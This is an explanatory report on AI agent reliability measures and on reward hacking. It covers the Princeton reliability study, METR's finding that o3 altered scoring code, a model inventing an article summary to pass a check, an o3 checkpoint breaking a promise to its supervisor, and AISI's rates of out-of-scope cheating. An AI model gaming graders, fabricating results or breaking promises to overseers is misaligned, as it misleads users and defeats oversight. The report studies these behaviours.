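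The 16 models averaged only about 1.06 positions per question. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a contradiction would be glaring, so they don't present the result as proof that the models are coherent. Developers also train models on many questions of this kind. Most of the models ran with reasoning off or set low, and none had a long task, so the study can't test the finding that errors become less consistent with longer reasoning.

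The study does weaken the link between misalignment and consistent failure. It also tested a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code, which other researchers use as a stand-in for a misaligned AI. This model took about 2.4 positions per question and gave five incompatible identities when asked who it was. Some of this inconsistency may be general damage from the training, which also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test by 16 percentage points. Still, a model can give alarming answers without holding to any one bad goal.

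Researchers at Princeton treat consistency between runs as part of an agent's reliability. *ScienceIDE* (2026), a benchmark built from scientific software, tested newer agents and found that 28 percent of model-task pairs included both a success and a failure in the first three attempts. Gemini's outcome changed on 33 of 85 tasks and Astra's on eight.

If the attempts are independent, the chance of a mixed result in three tries is 1 − *p*³ − (1 − *p*)³, which simplifies to 3*p*(1 − *p*), or three times the variance. That puts the average variance at about 0.13 for Gemini and 0.03 for Astra. Error-incoherence also depends on how often each model fails. Astra's would be about 0.31 if it failed a tenth of its attempts and 0.06 if it failed half of them. Astra is the steadier agent, but the number of changed outcomes alone doesn't show how steady its failures are.

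*MortarBench* (2026) tests agents on mortgage applications and poses each question with two different sets of documents. Gemini was 10.7 times as likely to get the second version wrong after getting the first wrong as after getting it right. The ratio was 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. *MortarBench* attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs rather than chance.

High ratios show that errors cluster on certain questions, but not whether the agent is guessing or consistently mistaken on them. For example, an agent might always get the easy half of the questions right and guess on the hard half with a 1 in 2 chance of being right. After a wrong answer, its chance of getting the same question wrong again is 1 in 2, compared with 1 in 6 after a right answer. The ratio is therefore 3, even though every error is due to chance. If only a fifth of the questions are hard,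 the ratio is 9.

Giving the same wrong answer twice is better evidence of a consistent mistake. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested whether models that take images as input could follow tangled paths and report a sequence of eight colours. With so many possible sequences, two random guesses would almost never match. Yet when a model failed on the same image in two runs, it gave the same wrong sequence 42 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the model. The figure for GPT-5.4 was 46.5 percent.

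These are clearly perception errors, because misreporting the colour of a line serves no plausible goal. When an agent keeps overspending or breaking a rule, the cause is less obvious, and repeating the same run won't reveal it. If the agent still fails in reruns where it has the right information and has clearly taken it in, the failure is much more likely to be a goal error.

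## Running the same task many times: the Princeton reliability study

Repeated runs can also show how reliable an agent is, whatever the cause of its failures. Researchers at Princeton University gave 15 models the same tasks several times, both under normal conditions and with deliberate disturbances. Over 24 months, the models' accuracy improved a great deal, but their reliability improved much less. In *New Paper*, their introduction to the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that the AI industry lacks good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it.

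### Measures from aviation and nuclear power

In engineering, reliability usually means the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Aircraft certification, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody can yet calculate such a figure for an agent, because it may encounter almost any website or request. People also don't agree on what counts as a failure, for example when an agent gets the right result in an unsafe way.

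The Princeton researchers instead looked for concerns that recur in the safety standards of several industries. Aviation software has to behave the same way every time. Automotive standards cover sensors in unfamiliar conditions. Nuclear engineers list the ways a plant can fail and estimate the likelihood and harm of each. The researchers derived twelve measures in four groups from these concerns.

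| Dimension | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs agree in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change or the request is reworded |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its success rate (calibration) and is higher when it succeeds (discrimination), plus a score that combines the two |
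| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are |

The tasks came from two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In the airline part of τ-bench, the agent changes bookings or issues refunds for simulated customers under the airline's rules. The researchers used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because the other 24 contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

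### Large gains in accuracy, smaller gains in reliability

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. These figures from Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* are averages over both benchmarks.

| Agent | Accuracy | Reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least accurate agent | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
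| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 62.2% | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (April 2025) | 52.8% | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 46.7% | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 79.1% | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
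| Most reliable agent | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |

Weak and strong agents differ most in predictability and much less in consistency. GPT-5.5 solves more than four times as many tasks as the least accurate agent but has the same consistency score.

Calibration, robustness and safety generally improve with model size, but consistency often does not. In both generations studied, Google's smaller Flash models had more consistent outcomes than its Pro models (0.73 versus 0.69, then 0.85 versus 0.81). The researchers suggest that larger models can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more between runs.

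Part of the explanation may be that an agent which always fails is perfectly consistent. On Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, the least accurate agent got 12.9 percent of answers right but tied for the highest outcome consistency, at 0.84.

### Two ways to measure the same inconsistency

When an agent passes a task with probability *p*, the variance, *p*(1 − *p*), can be no larger than 0.25, which it reaches when the agent passes half the time. The Princeton measure divides the variance by that maximum and subtracts the result from 1:

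**Outcome consistency = 1 − *p*(1 − *p*)/0.25 = (2*p* − 1)²**

An agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 runs scores (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64, and one that succeeds in 5 of 10 scores 0. The first version of the study mistakenly gave every task with mixed outcomes a score of 0, however rare the failures were. Four readers noticed the mistake, and the current results use the formula above.

Error-incoherence divides the same variance by the total error, 1 − *p*. The agent that succeeds in 9 of 10 runs scores 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which makes it look highly erratic even though it looks fairly consistent on the other measure.

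| Success rate on a task | Variance | Outcome consistency | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

Outcome consistency is the better guide for someone who wants to know whether the next run will turn out like the last.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was slightly steadier than GPT-5.2 but had higher error-incoherence. The scores in Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* are precise enough to work out roughly what each model did. They fit three runs of each task, although the study's protocol calls for five.

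| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Tasks failed every time | 7 or 8 of 26 | 2 or 3 of 26 |
| Tasks with mixed outcomes | 6 of 26 | 5 of 26 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.13 | 0.21 |

GPT-5.5 eliminated most of the steady failures but hardly any of the erratic ones. With so few tasks, the difference in consistency is only one task. Erratic failures can also become less common. By the same method, Gemini 2.5 Pro had mixed outcomes on ten airline tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro on six.

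### Knowing when they will fail

After each task, the agent rated its confidence in its result from 0 to 100. Calibration on the airline tasks improved from 0.728 for GPT-5.2 to 0.890 for GPT-5.5. Some of that improvement comes from higher accuracy alone. An agent that always claims to be 90 percent sure is 40 points overconfident if it succeeds half the time but only 10 points overconfident if it succeeds 80 percent of the time, even if it is no better at judging its own limits. Higher accuracy can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

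Discrimination, the harder test, is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2 scored 0.567 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.720. On GAIA, however, discrimination fell from 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.57 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while calibration rose from 0.63 to 0.79. The newer model's confidence ratings matched its overall success rate more closely but barely distinguished its successes from its failures.

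The tracker's predictability score is the combined measure, the Brier score. It is calculated as 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result. An agent with success rate *p* that gave *p* as its confidence on every task would score 1 − *p*(1 − *p*). With GPT-5.5's accuracy on the airline tasks, that score would be 0.837. GPT-5.5 scored 0.844, so rating each task individually improved its score very little. GPT-5.2 scored 0.695, worse than the 0.761 it would have got by always giving its success rate.

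Without useful warnings, an operator can't tell which cases need human review. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 refund requests and gets 200 wrong, and staff have time to check 200. If the agent's confidence ratings perfectly separate right results from wrong ones, staff can catch every error. If the ratings are no better than chance, staff will catch about 40 errors and would have to check all 1,000 requests to be sure of catching the rest.

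An agent that always fails on the same kind of request is easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because the operator can send those requests to a person. Unpredictable failures do less harm when people review all of the agent's work anyway, as many programmers do with coding assistants.

### Broken tools and reworded requests

Robustness is the agent's accuracy under a disturbance divided by its normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was mild. The researchers' software injected a fault, such as a timeout or server error, into 20 percent of tool calls. According to their outline of the code, the software then retried the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 percent chance of recovery on the first, second and third retry. The agent would see a fault only if all three retries failed, which would happen in 0.2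 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 2.1 percent of calls.

Rewording the requests caused more trouble. GPT-4o was told to rewrite each request as a hurried user might type it, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information. On GAIA, Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 69 percent of its normal accuracy and Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 88 percent. The most reliable agent on that benchmark kept only 77 percent.

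If the rewritten request contained everything the agent needed, misreading it was a perception error. Newer models generally make fewer such errors, but a high overall score doesn't guarantee a low error rate of this kind. Misreadings did less damage on the airline tasks, probably because the agent has few possible actions there. On GAIA, a slight misreading can lead the agent to run a different web search, and each later step builds on the mistake.

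### Why safety is not in the average

GPT-4o also read the logs for broken rules, such as changing a booking without permission, skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. The safety score combines frequency and severity:

**Safety = 1 − fraction of runs with a violation × average severity**

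A run's severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1, depending on its worst violation. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4 percent of runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 = 0.962.

The researchers report safety separately because an average can hide rare but severe failures. Including safety as a fourth dimension would raise GPT-5.5's reliability on these tasks from 0.885 to 0.904, even though the agent broke a rule in about one run in 16. Replit's agent once deleted Jason Lemkin's live database. An agent that did this once in a thousand runs would lose only a thousandth of a point on safety.

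The tests are also far too small to detect failures as rare as the aviation target of one in a billion flight hours. If an agent completed all 78 airline runs without a serious violation, its true rate of such violations could still be nearly 4 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

### How well the conclusion holds up

The claim that reliability improved only slightly depends partly on the scale. Even an agent that fails five tasks in six scores 0.69 for reliability, which leaves little room for improvement. A fairer comparison is each score's distance from perfect. On the airline tasks, that distance was about 40 percent smaller for GPT-5.5 than for GPT-5.2, almost as large a reduction as the 48 percent drop in failed runs.

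On GAIA, reliability clearly improved less than accuracy. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows that accuracy rose from 52.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76.2 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which halved the failures, while the reliability shortfall fell only from 0.22 to 0.18. The researchers report that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5's predecessor here is presumably GPT-5.2 with more reasoning, since the standard GPT-5.2 scored 0.72 for reliability and GPT-5.5 scored 0.79.

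The choice of benchmark can affect a reliability score more than the choice of model. Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability of 0.89 on the airline tasks but 0.79 on GAIA. That gap is wider than the gap between most of the model generations compared here. Two benchmarks are not enough to show which score is more typical of agents' work.

The weights also affect how agents rank. An agent with an accuracy of 27.6 percent scores higher than GPT-5.5 on consistency (0.76 to 0.72) but lower on predictability (0.59 to 0.82). The researchers accept that other weights are reasonable and that some uses, such as brainstorming, call for less consistency.

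A more serious objection is that the reliability study used only one scaffold for each benchmark. The same group's results on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research from its code, show how much the choice of scaffold can matter. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 33 percent with the general-purpose scaffold that the reliability study uses for GAIA and 78 percent with Claude Code, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. After also correcting some grading errors, the group now treats the benchmark as solved on its leaderboard, Princeton University's *HAL*. The CORE-Bench results are accuracy scores, but a scaffold that more than doubles accuracy could easily change consistency too.

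One fault in the GAIA scaffold, a missing software component, made agents fail every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet until the researchers fixed it. The outcome measure would have counted those failures as perfect consistency.

### Models released since

The tracker has no results for models released after May 2026, and evidence from elsewhere is mixed. The data company Toloka tested OpenAI's models on 711 office workflows. Its report, *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting*, says that every version of GPT-5.6 tested did worse than the matching version of GPT-5.5. In workflows where GPT-5.5 reliably succeeded and GPT-5.6 reliably failed, two thirds of the failures involved writing a wrong value or taking an unnecessary action, such as creating a duplicate record. The agent had usually found the right information, so many of these were probably judgement errors. Toloka sells AI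 evaluation and designed the test itself, but the result suggests that a more capable model can consistently fail at tasks its predecessor handled reliably.

Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that, on another of its tests, most models' success rates were 11 to 23 points lower when they had to pass a task all five times. If an agent had an 80 percent chance of passing every task, its success rate would fall 47 points, to 33 percent. The smaller drops Toloka measured suggest that most failures were concentrated on certain tasks.

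The *ScienceIDE* results are more encouraging. Applying the Princeton formula to them gives an outcome consistency of about 0.92 for Astra and about 0.65 for Gemini. No agent in the Princeton tracker averages above 0.87, but the tasks are different, so Astra's score doesn't prove that newer models are more consistent in general.

Reliability does not help if an agent reliably does the wrong thing. While checking their GAIA scaffold, the Princeton researchers found many cases of agents going straight to an online copy of the benchmark to look up the answers. They have since blocked the common sites that host it. Before that, an agent that copied the right answer in every run would have scored full marks for accuracy and outcome consistency.

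## Reinforcement learning and the exploitation of badly specified tasks

Some of the agents in the Princeton study found their answers in an online copy of the test. This is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's stated test in a way its designers did not intend. It is usually a goal error, because the agent competently pursues the score instead of the work the score should measure.

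Developers make models more capable partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for scoring well. The same training may also teach the model to pursue a high score by any means that works.

### How training can reward a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and a grader scores each attempt. The training algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever it did in the high-scoring attempts. The grader may be a program that runs tests or another model that compares answers with a list of criteria. Either kind checks only part of what the developers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the result as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that an imperfect measure breaks down under strong pressure to optimise it.

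A model can learn to exploit a task without any prior intent to cheat, as long as it happens to try a shortcut in one of its many attempts. The grader doesn't distinguish the shortcut from a real solution and gives it full marks. The training algorithm then makes the shortcut more likely, so the model tries it more often in the next round and collects more rewards for it.

A simplified calculation shows how fast this can go. Suppose the shortcut earns the reward with probability *s*, an honest attempt earns it with probability *h*, and each round of training makes both approaches more common in proportion to their success. Then:

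**New odds of taking the shortcut = old odds × *s*/*h***

If the shortcut always works and honest attempts succeed a quarter of the time, the odds of the agent taking the shortcut quadruple each round. A shortcut that starts in 1 percent of attempts reaches 14 percent after two rounds and 91 percent after five. Real algorithms take much smaller steps, but in the same direction.

Greater capability has two opposite effects on whether training reinforces a shortcut. A more capable model is more likely to find the shortcut, and training can't reinforce something the model never tries. But a more capable model also succeeds honestly more often, which reduces the shortcut's advantage. If honest attempts always succeed, the odds of the model taking the shortcut stop rising, though nothing lowers them.

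Experiments with deliberately flawed graders show the same pattern. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), an empty answer could earn the same top reward as a correct program, and after training 49.8 percent of a model's responses exploited this. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes graders with planted biases, such as giving higher scores to answers that praise themselves. After some point in training, the grader's score kept rising while a cleaner measure of quality levelled off or fell, though the timing varied widely.

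A habit of gaming one task can spread to others. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that one small model's rate of gaming on a separate coding test rose from 3 to 38 percent after training on number puzzles with an exploitable grader. Part of the increase may have come from an earlier training stage, in which the model learned from written examples.

### METR's report of 2025

In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, which collected examples from several developers' models. The models had altered the scoring code or obtained the answers used to check their work. OpenAI's o3 did this in 0.7 percent of runs on a broad set of software tasks and more than 43 times as often on a set of AI research tasks, possibly because it could read the whole scoring function in the research tasks.

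Earlier cases of specification gaming were easier to explain. The AI that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners did not know what the objects in the game represented or how people meant it to be played. Modern language models understand much more about what people want. After o3 had planned one of its exploits, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its actions matched what the user wanted.

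Like the Replit agent's confession, o3's "no" is weak evidence of why it acted. But it shows that the model could tell an exploit from a solution on that task, so a knowledge error about what the user wanted is unlikely.

Instructions didn't help much either. When METR added requests to solve the task as intended or not to cheat, o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. It did so in 14 of 20 runs even when the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences. METR acknowledges that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might have recognised this. A small follow-up, *Reproducing METR's RE-bench reward hacking results*, found o3 cheating in 10 of 10 runs, and clearer instructions made no difference. An instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to 3 of 10, so how the model interpreted the task may have mattered.

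METR's explanation was that its tests are more like the environments in which models learn to get high scores than those in which they learn to follow instructions. But METR tested finished models, so it could not show that reinforcement learning was responsible.

### Before and after reasoning training

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared models before and after reasoning training, the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to work through a problem before answering. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its users or developers would not want.

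| Setting | What counts as gaming |
|---|---|
| Customer service | Giving the rating link to angry customers less often than to friendly ones |
| Email assistant | Telling the user to ignore an email that recommends a different email assistant |
| Sales | Recording an invalid sale to reach a quota |
| Multiple choice: revealed score | Choosing a wrong answer after learning that it will score highly |
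| Multiple choice: rewarded action | Choosing an undesirable action because it brings a high reward |
| Data entry | Inventing an answer to a task whose description is missing |
| Coding, easy problems | Passing every test, including one that is wrong |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |

They ran four pairs of open models through these settings. In three pairs, including DeepSeek V3 and R1, the first model did no special reasoning and the second was trained from it with reinforcement learning. In the fourth pair, from the OLMo family, the first model had already learned to imitate the reasoning of other trained models.

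Gaming increased after training in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent. The OLMo pair had the smallest increase, as expected given its head start. Gaming rose by an average of 301 percent in the three coding settings, which include data entry, and by 43 percent in the other five.

Letting a trained model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models gamed more at high reasoning effort than at low, but for three of them the margins of error overlapped. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming. The two Claude models gamed at least as much with reasoning turned off as at any other level, so more reasoning doesn't always increase gaming.

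Explicit instructions not to use the particular exploit reduced gaming in every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which rarely gamed to begin with. The instructions nearly eliminated invalid sales but made much less difference in the coding problems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues point out that developers often can't give such specific instructions because nobody has discovered the exploit yet.

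### The missing article

The data-entry setting shows how an ordinary office task can produce a goal error. The agent finds a folder with three task files, a results file and a short scoring program. The user asks it to complete the tasks and save the answers, and says a check will follow. According to the prompt, the check only looks for an answer to every task in roughly the right format.

One of the tasks is to summarise an article, but the article's file is empty. A careful assistant would leave the answer out or report the problem. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 noticed that the article was missing, read the scoring program, and made up a summary in the format the program would accept.

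This was a goal error, because the agent was working towards a pass instead of a useful set of results. It did what it had planned, so this was not an execution error, and it noticed the empty file, so it was not a perception error. Nor did the missing article make this a knowledge error. An agent that invents a quiz answer because it lacks a fact makes a knowledge error, but it is still trying to answer correctly. This agent could not have been trying to summarise the article correctly, and its plan to satisfy the format check didn't depend on knowing anything about the article.

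The agent may also have made a judgement error, thinking the user would prefer a placeholder to a gap. The prompt gives some support to that reading because it mentions an answer for every task. When the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to skip any task it couldn't solve, invented answers fell below 3 percent for every model except Grok 4, which fell to 7 percent. That sentence removed most of the problem by making an honest result acceptable, but a similar option helped much less with the coding problems.

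### Two DeepSeek models

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also looks at models from one family. Its tasks involve several steps of work with data, logs or code, and each can be solved honestly. Shortcuts include skipping a required check, using answers left near the task files, and tampering with the measurement.

DeepSeek-V3, which learned mainly from examples after pretraining, took such shortcuts in 0.6 percent of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, took them in 13.9 percent. The margins of error are consistent with about 2 flagged runs out of 275 for V3 and 38 out of 275 for R1-Zero. V3's exact rate is therefore uncertain, but the difference between the models is far too large to be chance, and it appeared in all four groups of tasks.

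The two models share their architecture and pretraining but differ in all later training. R1-Zero also missed the training on examples that might have taught it to work in the expected way, so some of the gap could come from that omission. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of AI evaluation, describes it as suggestive evidence from one family of models. In the eight-setting study, the increase from V3 to R1, which was trained more fully than R1-Zero, was only 56 percent.

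### What the model believes about its grader

A model that games a test may be repeating one learned trick out of habit, or it may be reward-seeking, meaning that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader will reward, even when that conflicts with what users or developers want. A reward-seeking model can behave well for as long as it believes the grader rewards good behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a model that was asked for a random odd number but answered 4 when a stray block of data suggested that a grader rewarded even numbers.

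To detect reward-seeking in a model that behaves well, researchers have to change what it believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using checkpoints of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

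The researchers trained each checkpoint further on thousands of invented news articles, memos and academic papers that treated the grader's preferences as established facts. They chose this over stating the preferences in the prompt because the model might disbelieve a prompt or suspect a test. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

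One belief on its own would not be enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it to please them. The researchers therefore made two copies of each checkpoint. For one copy, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is the difference between the copies:

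**Grader gap = rate of a behaviour when the grader favours it − rate when the grader favours the opposite**

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but it can't finish its coding task without that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
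|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The early checkpoint's odds of breaking the promise roughly doubled when it believed a grader would reward finishing, while the late checkpoint's odds rose about 68-fold.

Believing that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped the late checkpoint from breaking its promise. The other set of documents didn't make it dishonest, since it had broken the promise about as often before reading any documents. The early checkpoint broke its promise less often after reading either set. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made both copies of the early checkpoint more honest.

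In one run the researchers chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would only run the tests, wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor", and went ahead. This is a very clear goal error, because the model had the relevant information and wrote down the conflict before acting. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, also produced a small gap for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

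The researchers checked the method on models with known habits. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two of them to exploit coding tests. On one measure of coding style, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. The method was less successful with a model trained to please users, which still favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

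The o3 results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and the checkpoints lacked the safety training that a released model receives. They show that training for capability can produce reward-seeking, but they don't show how much of it remains in the released model.

### Skill or inclination

There is a less worrying explanation for the increases. Weak models may be just as inclined to cheat but unable to do it. The two factors combine like this:

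**Gaming rate = chance that the model can carry out a shortcut × chance that it takes one when it can**

Suppose a model takes one in ten of the shortcuts it can carry out. If training raises the share of tasks on which it can carry one out from 20 to 80 percent, its gaming rate rises from 2 to 8 percent. That 300 percent increase is almost exactly the average in the coding settings, and it requires no change in the model's inclination to take shortcuts.

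Skill explains some of the evidence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that visible gaming appeared only above a certain model size, together with signs that the model could predict what the grader would accept. Before reasoning training, some models in the data-entry setting got too little done to cheat. Lack of skill therefore remains a possible explanation for the results in that setting, as it does for the coding problems.

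Greater capability can also make a model appear to reward hack less. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones, and treats the gap as reward hacking. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none had a gap of zero. But a weak model may fail the hidden tests because it can't write better code, which would be a judgement error rather than reward hacking.

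The best evidence against the skill explanation comes from settings where gaming takes almost no ability. In the multiple-choice setting with a revealed score, the prompt states which wrong answer the grader rewards, and the model only has to choose it. The other multiple-choice setting is just as easy to game, and the customer service and email settings require little more than leaving out a link or writing "ignore". Gaming rose after reasoning training in all but one of the eight settings, so it rose in at least three of these four.

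The o3 experiments provide stronger evidence. Besides honesty, Højmark and colleagues tested three programming style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Every checkpoint could use either style, but across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints followed the grader's preference more strongly, while their choices between users, leadership and a fictional EU law changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on some tasks and mixed on others. The promise test supports the same conclusion, because the early checkpoint already broke its promise often enough to show that it could.

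Later checkpoints might still be better at remembering the documents, but then their choices between the other parties would probably have shifted too. The researchers tested this and several other explanations, and none adequately accounted for the trend.

The DeepSeek comparison falls in between. The two models completed similar shares of the tasks, 77.8 percent for V3 and 81.2 percent for R1-Zero, so general ability can't explain much of the difference. V3 could also find some shortcuts, and its rate of using them rose from 0.6 to 3.9 percent on harder versions of the tasks, which required more honest work but offered the same shortcuts. But success at a task doesn't measure skill at finding shortcuts, and R1-Zero may have noticed more of them.

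Reasoning training therefore seems to increase both skill and inclination. If inclination rose by 43 percent in coding, as gaming did elsewhere, skill would account for the remaining factor of about 2.8 in the fourfold increase. That split is rough, because inclination may have risen more in coding. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that developers do much of their reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where models may have learned to exploit tests.

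### The training or the grader

Reinforcement learning could increase gaming by rewarding exploits in flawed tasks, or by making a model pursue high scores more strongly even when the tasks are sound. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations without access to the original training tasks.

A control experiment in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) suggests that flaws in the training tasks cause the exploitation. The researchers taught two versions of a small open model a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained each version with reinforcement learning, either on coding tasks with exploitable graders or on ordinary bug-fixing tasks with protected tests. Finally, they gave the trained models problems that no honest solution could pass.

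| Version | After exploitable tasks | After ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52% | 0.5% |
| Second | 13% | 6.4% |

On a second set of impossible problems, cheating fell below its original rate after ordinary training. These results suggest that a model can learn to code better through reinforcement learning without learning to cheat much more. But the evidence is thin, because Khursheed and colleagues ran the control only once per version, and the two kinds of training used different tasks as well as different graders. Ordinary training also raised the first version's rate of gaming on a set of mostly written tasks from 23 to 30 percent.

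Models trained on exploitable tasks don't always learn to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that it was unexpectedly hard to get models to game coding problems through reinforcement learning, even with 26 types of exploit available. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models don't readily generalize reward hacking from one problem to another, and found that OpenAI's open models do so much more easily.

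If the grader is the main cause of shortcuts, developers can fix it. Thaman protected the scoring files, checked each step and limited what agents could read. Across 13 models, shortcuts fell from 6.5 to 0.8 percent of runs, while the task success rate barely changed. These changes removed opportunities for shortcuts during a test but did not retrain the models, so the result does not show what the models would do with a flaw that nobody had found.

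METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating rewards any cheating the monitor misses, so the model may learn to cheat more subtly. It suggests using the monitor to find flaws in the scoring and then fixing them, which takes more work but doesn't train the model to evade detection.

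## Rule-breaking compared across models of rising capability

Reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to game its tasks, but developers also repair flawed graders and train models to behave well before releasing them. Researchers give several released models the same tests to find out whether the more capable ones break rules more often. So far, the rate of rule-breaking has not risen or fallen steadily with capability. It differs widely between companies and is very low for some of the newest models, though a low rate can also mean that a model has recognised the test.

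### Five models and one set of cyber tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the UK government, published a comparison of rule-breaking across models of rising capability in July 2026. In its cybersecurity evaluations, a model must hack a simulated computer system to find a hidden string of characters, while staying within a stated scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside the scope or breaking a rule to reach the goal by a shortcut the task was not meant to permit. Examples include looking up a solution online and attacking a system that isn't the target.

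The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* gives the rates, which cover 475 runs of each model.

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

AISI found no clear trend with capability and concludes that a model's training, including its alignment training, strongly influences how often it cheats. The figures fit that conclusion, since the three OpenAI models together cheated in 12.7 percent of runs and the two Anthropic models in 8.4 percent, a gap that chance would rarely produce if the runs were independent. Each model's rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is too large to distinguish the three OpenAI models from one another. The comparison could also easily have missed a trend with capability, because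 it covers only five leading models from two companies, and their capabilities span a narrow range.

Older results cover more models but very few cases. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, searched the logs from another set of cyber tasks for cases where an agent solved a task by finding the solution online. It found three for GPT-5, one for o3, and none for the other models, which included GPT-4o and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.

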